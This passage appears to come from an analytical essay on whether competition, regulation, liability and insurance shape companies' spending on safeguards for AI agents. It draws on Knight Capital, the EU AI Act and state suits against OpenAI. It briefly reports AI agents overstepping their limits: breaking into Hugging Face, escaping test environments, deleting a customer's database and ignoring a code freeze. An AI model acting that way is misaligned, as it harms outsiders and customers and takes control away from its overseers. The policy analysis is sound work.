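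This is close to the case in Kunreuther and Heal's model where protection costs 15 and a firm protects itself if the other firm does. Anthropic calls the situation a "collective action problem". Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition in a post announcing the change. It said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had reached a dangerous level, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest security standards alone, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called meeting one of them "currently not possible". A company may drop a promise it can't keep even if it has no rivals, so the decision can't be attributed to competition alone.

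Competition is also a convenient explanation for a company to give, since it places some of the responsibility on other companies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the subject think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now place no value on such promises from any developer.

The change is good evidence that a developer expects competition to limit what it can promise, but weak evidence that Anthropic spent less on safety. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others went ahead, and the new version added duties, including publishing a risk report every three to six months. The policy is also about catastrophes, so it doesn't determine whether a coding agent asks before deleting a file.

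The older policy provides some counterevidence. To comply with it, Anthropic built filters against requests related to chemical and biological weapons and activated the required level of protection in May 2025. Anthropic describes the cost as reasonable and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its original announcement. If Anthropic's example influenced them, competition can also spread safeguards, at least while they are affordable.

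### The pauses and the shelved release

Six months after Anthropic weakened its pledge, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work. Axios reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

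In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition keeps every developer from slowing down. Shelving a finished model is particularly costly because the company has already paid for it and leaves customers with an older one. In this case, OpenAI also acted on its own test results, before any customer had used the model.

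However, a developer's short pause is only weak evidence that it isn't in an intense race. Gan set up a model to produce intense racing, and in it a developer that is level with two rivals has a 33.3% chance of winning the prize. If it arrives two weeks late and the others don't change their speed, its chance falls only to about 32.6%. If it alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, it would arrive 51 months late and its chance would fall to about 1%.

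Both companies also paused at about the same time, which reduced what each could lose to the other. Both had just had accidents that harmed outsiders and drew public and official attention. The pauses show that developers will give up some speed after a serious failure, but not what they would have spent to prevent it.

### Do firms pay before a failure or after it?

Railway's repair after the PocketOS deletion is one of the best-documented examples of a company acting after a failure. Within about a week, the company had extended the dashboard's 48-hour undo to its API. Abdelwahab admits that Railway had already built many of the protections it needed and that the agent bypassed them through an old route.

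The change took days, so it probably didn't cost much, and Railway is unlikely to have left it out to save money while competing with other hosting companies. Railway may have wanted to avoid disrupting customers' existing scripts, or nobody may have treated the gap as urgent. Either explanation fits Rasmussen's account better than Armstrong's.

Railway had a warning eleven days earlier, when another customer lost a database through the same API, but it made the repair only after Crane's post about PocketOS had attracted wide attention. In the first model above, publicity would increase the hosting company's share of the loss, because the company might lose other customers. With only two losses to compare, we can't be sure that publicity prompted the repair.

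Microsoft responded to its November outage on a much larger scale. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) relays a Reuters report on internal memos that made preventing and handling such failures the company's most urgent work. During the outage, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats because the data they needed was spread across several systems. Microsoft now wants to resolve worldwide incidents within an hour.

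Lamanna told staff that the outage had used up roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures. If he was counting hours, this implies Microsoft considers about 2.4 hours of disruption a year acceptable. A company with such a target is already paying for reliability, and Microsoft did have two gateways of different design before the outage, but it hadn't tested them well enough against the failure that occurred.

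The plan includes using more AI agents to help engineers find the cause of a problem. This could save time, but agents that reach their data through the failing service would be unavailable when engineers most needed them. Landymore also notes that Microsoft has been cutting staff and has offered buyouts to 60,000 more employees. The company's safety campaign therefore conflicts with its push for efficiency, as in Rasmussen's account.

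| Company | Protection before the failure | Protection added or promised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | Offsite copies, a 48-hour undo on the dashboard | The same undo on the API, delayed deletion of backups |
| Replit | Rollback to an earlier version | Separate test and live databases, a planning mode |
| OpenAI | Isolated test machines, monitoring | Better monitoring, a 30-minute limit for dealing with severe alerts |
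| Microsoft | A second gateway, automatic failover, internal partitions | Separate pools of capacity, a one-hour recovery goal |

All four companies had paid for some protection before anything went wrong. Railway's offsite copies are the best example, since they saved PocketOS's data and customers hadn't needed to ask for them. But each company left a gap that it began to fix only after the failure became public.

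This comparison is biased towards late repairs, because when a company fixes a weakness in time, there is usually no accident and no news story. We would need to know about those early repairs to estimate how often firms act in time.

### The missing spending figures

No AI developer or hosting company appears to regularly publish what it spends on safeguards. Without those figures, it's impossible to tell whether competition reduces that spending, or by how much.

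The closest public sources don't measure spending on safeguards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index (2026)* collects six categories of information on 30 widely used agents: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. None of these categories covers spending. Such an index also depends largely on what developers disclose, and a developer can have good safeguards without describing them or publish a long safety document without spending much. Anthropic's risk reports describe its protections but not how much it spends on them. The 5% of computing power that goes to safety in Gan's model is an assumption.

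Even complete accounts of safety spending would need careful interpretation, because a company could spend less and be safer. Railway's extra undo period, for example, may have improved safety more than a far more expensive monitoring system. Spending also tends to rise after an accident, so the companies with the most accidents could look the most responsible.

A better test would follow the same companies over time. Researchers could record how much each company spends on isolation, backups, monitoring and staff per million actions its agents take, then see how that changes when a strong rival enters the market or cuts its prices. If competition causes underspending, we would expect companies to cut spending most on safeguards that protect outsiders and least on those that customers can see. Companies could give these figures to a third party in confidence without revealing how any safeguard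 works, but they have little reason to do so.

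## Can regulation, liability and insurance raise that spending?

A government can require safeguards without knowing what a company spends on them. US financial regulators did this for automated trading in 2010, requiring much the same protections that AI agents need. Less than two years later, a broker subject to their rule lost a very large sum in under an hour.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

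On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because one of its programs kept making trades that nobody had ordered. The program was an ordinary order router, which splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the causes back nine years in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

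In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

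When the market opened on 1 August, the setting started Power Peg on the eighth server, with no working counter. Knight's staff couldn't find the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg too. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

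Knight's trading also changed the prices other traders got, some for the better and some for the worse. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

### The limit that wasn't connected

The SEC's Market Access Rule requires a broker to have automatic controls that block certain orders before they reach an exchange. The controls must stop orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look mistaken because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. With narrow exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't loosen them. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

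Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades were piling up, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, so a connected limit could have prevented nearly all of the loss. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that showed the positions but not the limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Likewise, no software enforced Lemkin's code freeze at Replit.

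Knight also had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

### What did the rule achieve?

Knight believed it was complying. Its compliance department had listed the company's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In later reviews, staff disagreed about whether they were supposed to evaluate the controls or just confirm that the controls existed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that it complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting mistake he hadn't noticed.

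Knight had also missed a chance to find the problem. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026 when it repaired the service its agents had broken and then restarted the tests.

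Knight bore a huge loss itself, so it had a strong financial reason to connect the limit. The usual economic explanation for underspending, that the losses fall on somebody else, therefore doesn't fit this case well. Rasmussen's account of drift fits better, since nobody seems to have decided that the protection wasn't worth its cost.

This also means a fine could have added little to Knight's incentives. The company paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under the rule, according to an SEC (2013) press release. That is about one thirty-eighth of what the accident had already cost. The rule would have been more useful if it had exposed the gap before the accident. An examiner could have sent faulty orders through a test copy of the router and seen that nothing stopped them. Instead, Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review its software deployment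 and its limits after the loss, as part of the settlement.

Still, one failure doesn't show that the rule was useless. Other brokers may have connected their limits to comply, and the accidents they avoided would have left no record.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Paragraph 4 of *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Companies may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans".

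Because the article says "may", a company can comply without a backup if it makes the system robust in some other way. The article also doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions. One advantage of the loose wording is that it doesn't require every agent to halt at the first fault, which would be wrong for an agent halfway through moving live orders.

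Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override it and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The safe state matters because an off switch alone could leave the work half done. The article also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. A company could meet that requirement with a training course while its reviewers still approved almost everything. A test with planted commands, like Anthropic's, would be better evidence of compliance.

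Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, along with AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. The definition would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that maintains a car rental company's database, even if its token lets it delete everything. So these articles probably wouldn't have applied to the PocketOS agent even if the company had been European.

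The duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay covers most of the high-risk duties in the chapter containing Articles 14 and 15. Nobody can yet measure whether the duties make companies spend more.

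### Voluntary promises and outside audits

In the United States, major AI companies have signed an agreement organised by the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes it as nonbinding, and the agreement sets no penalty for companies that break it.

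Even a voluntary promise can have some legal force, because a company that tells the public it has a safeguard may be liable for deception if it doesn't have one. California is making this kind of argument against OpenAI. But companies may respond to this liability by promising less.

Some members of Congress want to go further with a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Knight's experience suggests that an audit is more useful if the auditor tests the controls. Trying to get a bad order past Knight's controls would have exposed weaknesses that an auditor reading a list of them would probably have missed. Having several auditing firms would also help, so that developers don't all depend on one, as three did on Irregular.

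### Making the company pay

Liability leaves the choice of safeguard to the company but makes it bear more of the loss. The hosting company in the previous section would buy its £3 million safeguard only if it bore more than 37.5% of the losses. It would buy the safeguard if its victims could recover all their losses in court.

Courts can shift losses to a company through negligence, which applies only if the company took too little care, or through strict liability, which applies however careful it was. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the losses it could be expected to prevent. The hosting company would fail that test. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June 2026, relies on both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI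 and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

In theory, either negligence or strict liability would persuade the host to buy the safeguard. In practice, a victim who sues for negligence has to show which precaution was missing, and the evidence is usually in the host's own logs. Strict liability avoids that problem, but it also makes the host pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, so the host may withdraw useful services.

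Neither approach works well against a company that can't pay. Suppose a small toolmaker with £2 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a £50 million loss. The expected harm is £500,000 a year, but the toolmaker can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is £20,000. It would refuse to spend £100,000 on a safeguard that removed the whole risk.

### The suits against OpenAI

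On 16 November 2026, California filed the first lawsuit by a state over attacks by AI agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its precautions, and that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a large number of people.

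The complaint makes a legal version of the economists' argument, contending that businesses and the public shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' experiments.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major developer has found. He also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

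At least one of them needs checking. The complaint mentions attacks on or unauthorised access to foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". If this refers to the Medicare statistics portal, it conflicts with the Australian authorities' statement that the portal didn't handle medical records.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times. The penalties would total $400,000 if 80 cases each counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, or about $88 million if each of the roughly 17,600 attack actions against Hugging Face counted instead. The state is also asking the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order changes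 to OpenAI's testing. Such an order could affect spending more than the penalties would, because it could require particular safeguards.

Suits like this could also make companies less open. NPR notes that California drew on OpenAI's own disclosures. A developer that finds an old break-in in its logs might conclude that reporting it will only help the next plaintiff. California would presumably answer that OpenAI disclosed too little, since the complaint accuses it of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. A legal duty to report incidents, with lower penalties for prompt reports, would give developers less reason to keep quiet.

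The other state suits have less to do with agents. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI separately, mainly over harm to children and other ChatGPT users. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls and age-specific protections. Kansas also cites agents that hacked into other companies, as quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. Some of the states want a remedy that goes far beyond making OpenAI pay for past harm. They want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

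The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside five OpenAI companies. Personal liability gives an executive a reason to ask harder questions, but Knight's chief executive had to sign a certificate in his own name and still didn't find the gap.

### Who pays under the contracts?

Most companies that lose data to an agent will have a contract with its supplier, and that contract will usually limit what they can recover. Business software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year and exclude lost profits.

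PocketOS was in the middle of a chain of contracts. Railway and Cursor were its suppliers, Anthropic supplied Cursor, and car rental firms were its customers. A driver left without a car would normally complain to the rental firm, which would seek compensation from PocketOS, which would seek it from Railway or Cursor. A liability cap in any of these contracts stops most of the loss from passing further up the chain.

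Suppose a company like PocketOS pays its host £200 a month and loses £100,000 when an agent deletes its database. If the host's liability is capped at one year's fees, the company could recover at most £2,400, or 2.4% of the loss, well below the 37.5% at which the host in the earlier example would pay for its safeguard. The host might still add an undo period to protect its reputation.

There are good reasons to cap a host's liability. The customer knows what its data are worth and can keep a separate copy, while the host may charge the same £200 to a hobbyist and to a company that would collapse without its database. A host that had to cover every customer's full loss would charge all of them more. But this argument is weaker when customers don't know about a risk, such as the gap in Railway's API, and so can't plan their backups around it.

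A contract doesn't bind outsiders, so Hugging Face could try to recover its clean-up costs from OpenAI whatever OpenAI had agreed with its contractors. However, courts in many places restrict claims by outsiders for purely financial losses, so even a blameless company might not recover everything.

### Can insurers price a shared failure?

Insurers could raise spending by charging careless companies more. Suppose a shop's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a £100,000 loss, and a separate backup that costs £600 a year would reduce that chance to 0.2%. The backup saves £800 a year in expected losses. But if the shop has full insurance at a fixed price, the saving goes to the insurer, and the shop has no reason to buy the backup. To change that, the insurer has to offer a discount of more than £600 or make the backup a condition of cover.

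The insurer then has to check that the backup exists and works. Relying on a tick-box form would repeat Knight's mistake. An insurer has a better reason to check than Knight's compliance staff did, because it pays if the check is wrong. Competition could weaken that motive, since a rival might win clients by asking fewer questions.

Pricing is harder when one fault can strike many clients at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops like this one, without the backup.

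| What causes the losses | Average claims per year | Claims in a very bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes at each shop | £10 million | About £13 million |
| One fault, once a century on average, that hits every shop | £10 million | £1 billion |

Average claims are the same in both cases, so a premium of £1,000 per shop would cover them. But in the second case the insurer needs access to £1 billion. If investors want 5% a year for putting that money at risk, this adds £50 million a year, or £5,000 per shop. Real agents have different tasks and permissions, so a faulty model update wouldn't hit every client. But even a small shared risk can account for most of the reserve an insurer needs, just as shared causes account for most failures of redundant checks.

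Data won't solve this quickly. Three years of claims from 10,000 shops would give an insurer a good estimate of the separate mistakes but only three years' experience of shared ones. If a shared failure happens once in 20 years on average, there is an 86% chance that the insurer won't see one in those three years, and the models will have changed by then.

Insurers can protect themselves by capping what they pay for any one event, but then each client gets less when many claim at once. With a cap of £50 million, each of the 10,000 shops would get £5,000 towards its £100,000 loss. Insurers can also refuse the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A business whose insurer adopts them may no longer have cover for some of the harm its agent does to others.

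In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering specialist cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This cover is better suited to a gradual decline in accuracy, which an insurer can measure, than to a case like PocketOS, because an agent with an excellent average record can still delete a database.

Governments could make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers. The toolmaker with £2 million in assets would then face a premium of at least £500,000, so it would pay £100,000 to remove the risk. But this works only if an insurer will sell the policy at a price that reflects the risk.

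### Small firms and slower adoption

Compliance often costs about the same whatever the size of the company. A £50,000 audit would take 5% of revenue from a company with sales of £1 million, but only 0.005% from one with sales of £1 billion. A rule that applied equally to both could drive small companies out of the market without making the large ones much safer.

Regulators can reduce this burden by placing duties on companies that can protect many people with one fix. For example, a hosting company that adds an undo period protects all its customers, including those with no security staff. Requiring every customer to commission an audit would cost far more and might still miss the gap.

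Rules can also delay agents that are worth having. Suppose an agent saves a company £100,000 a year and causes £10,000 a year of expected losses. Delaying it by a year gives up £90,000. If the delay halves the later losses, it saves £5,000 a year and takes 18 years to pay for itself. But if the agent also imposes £200,000 a year of expected losses on outsiders, every year of delay is a net gain. The case for strict rules is therefore much stronger for agents that can reach other people's systems than for those confined to a company's own data.

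OpenAI's Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI safeguards in a post to seat belts, better roads and traffic laws, which made driving safer without stopping it (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The comparison is a fair argument against banning agents, but it doesn't support leaving safeguards to voluntary agreements, since traffic laws are compulsory.
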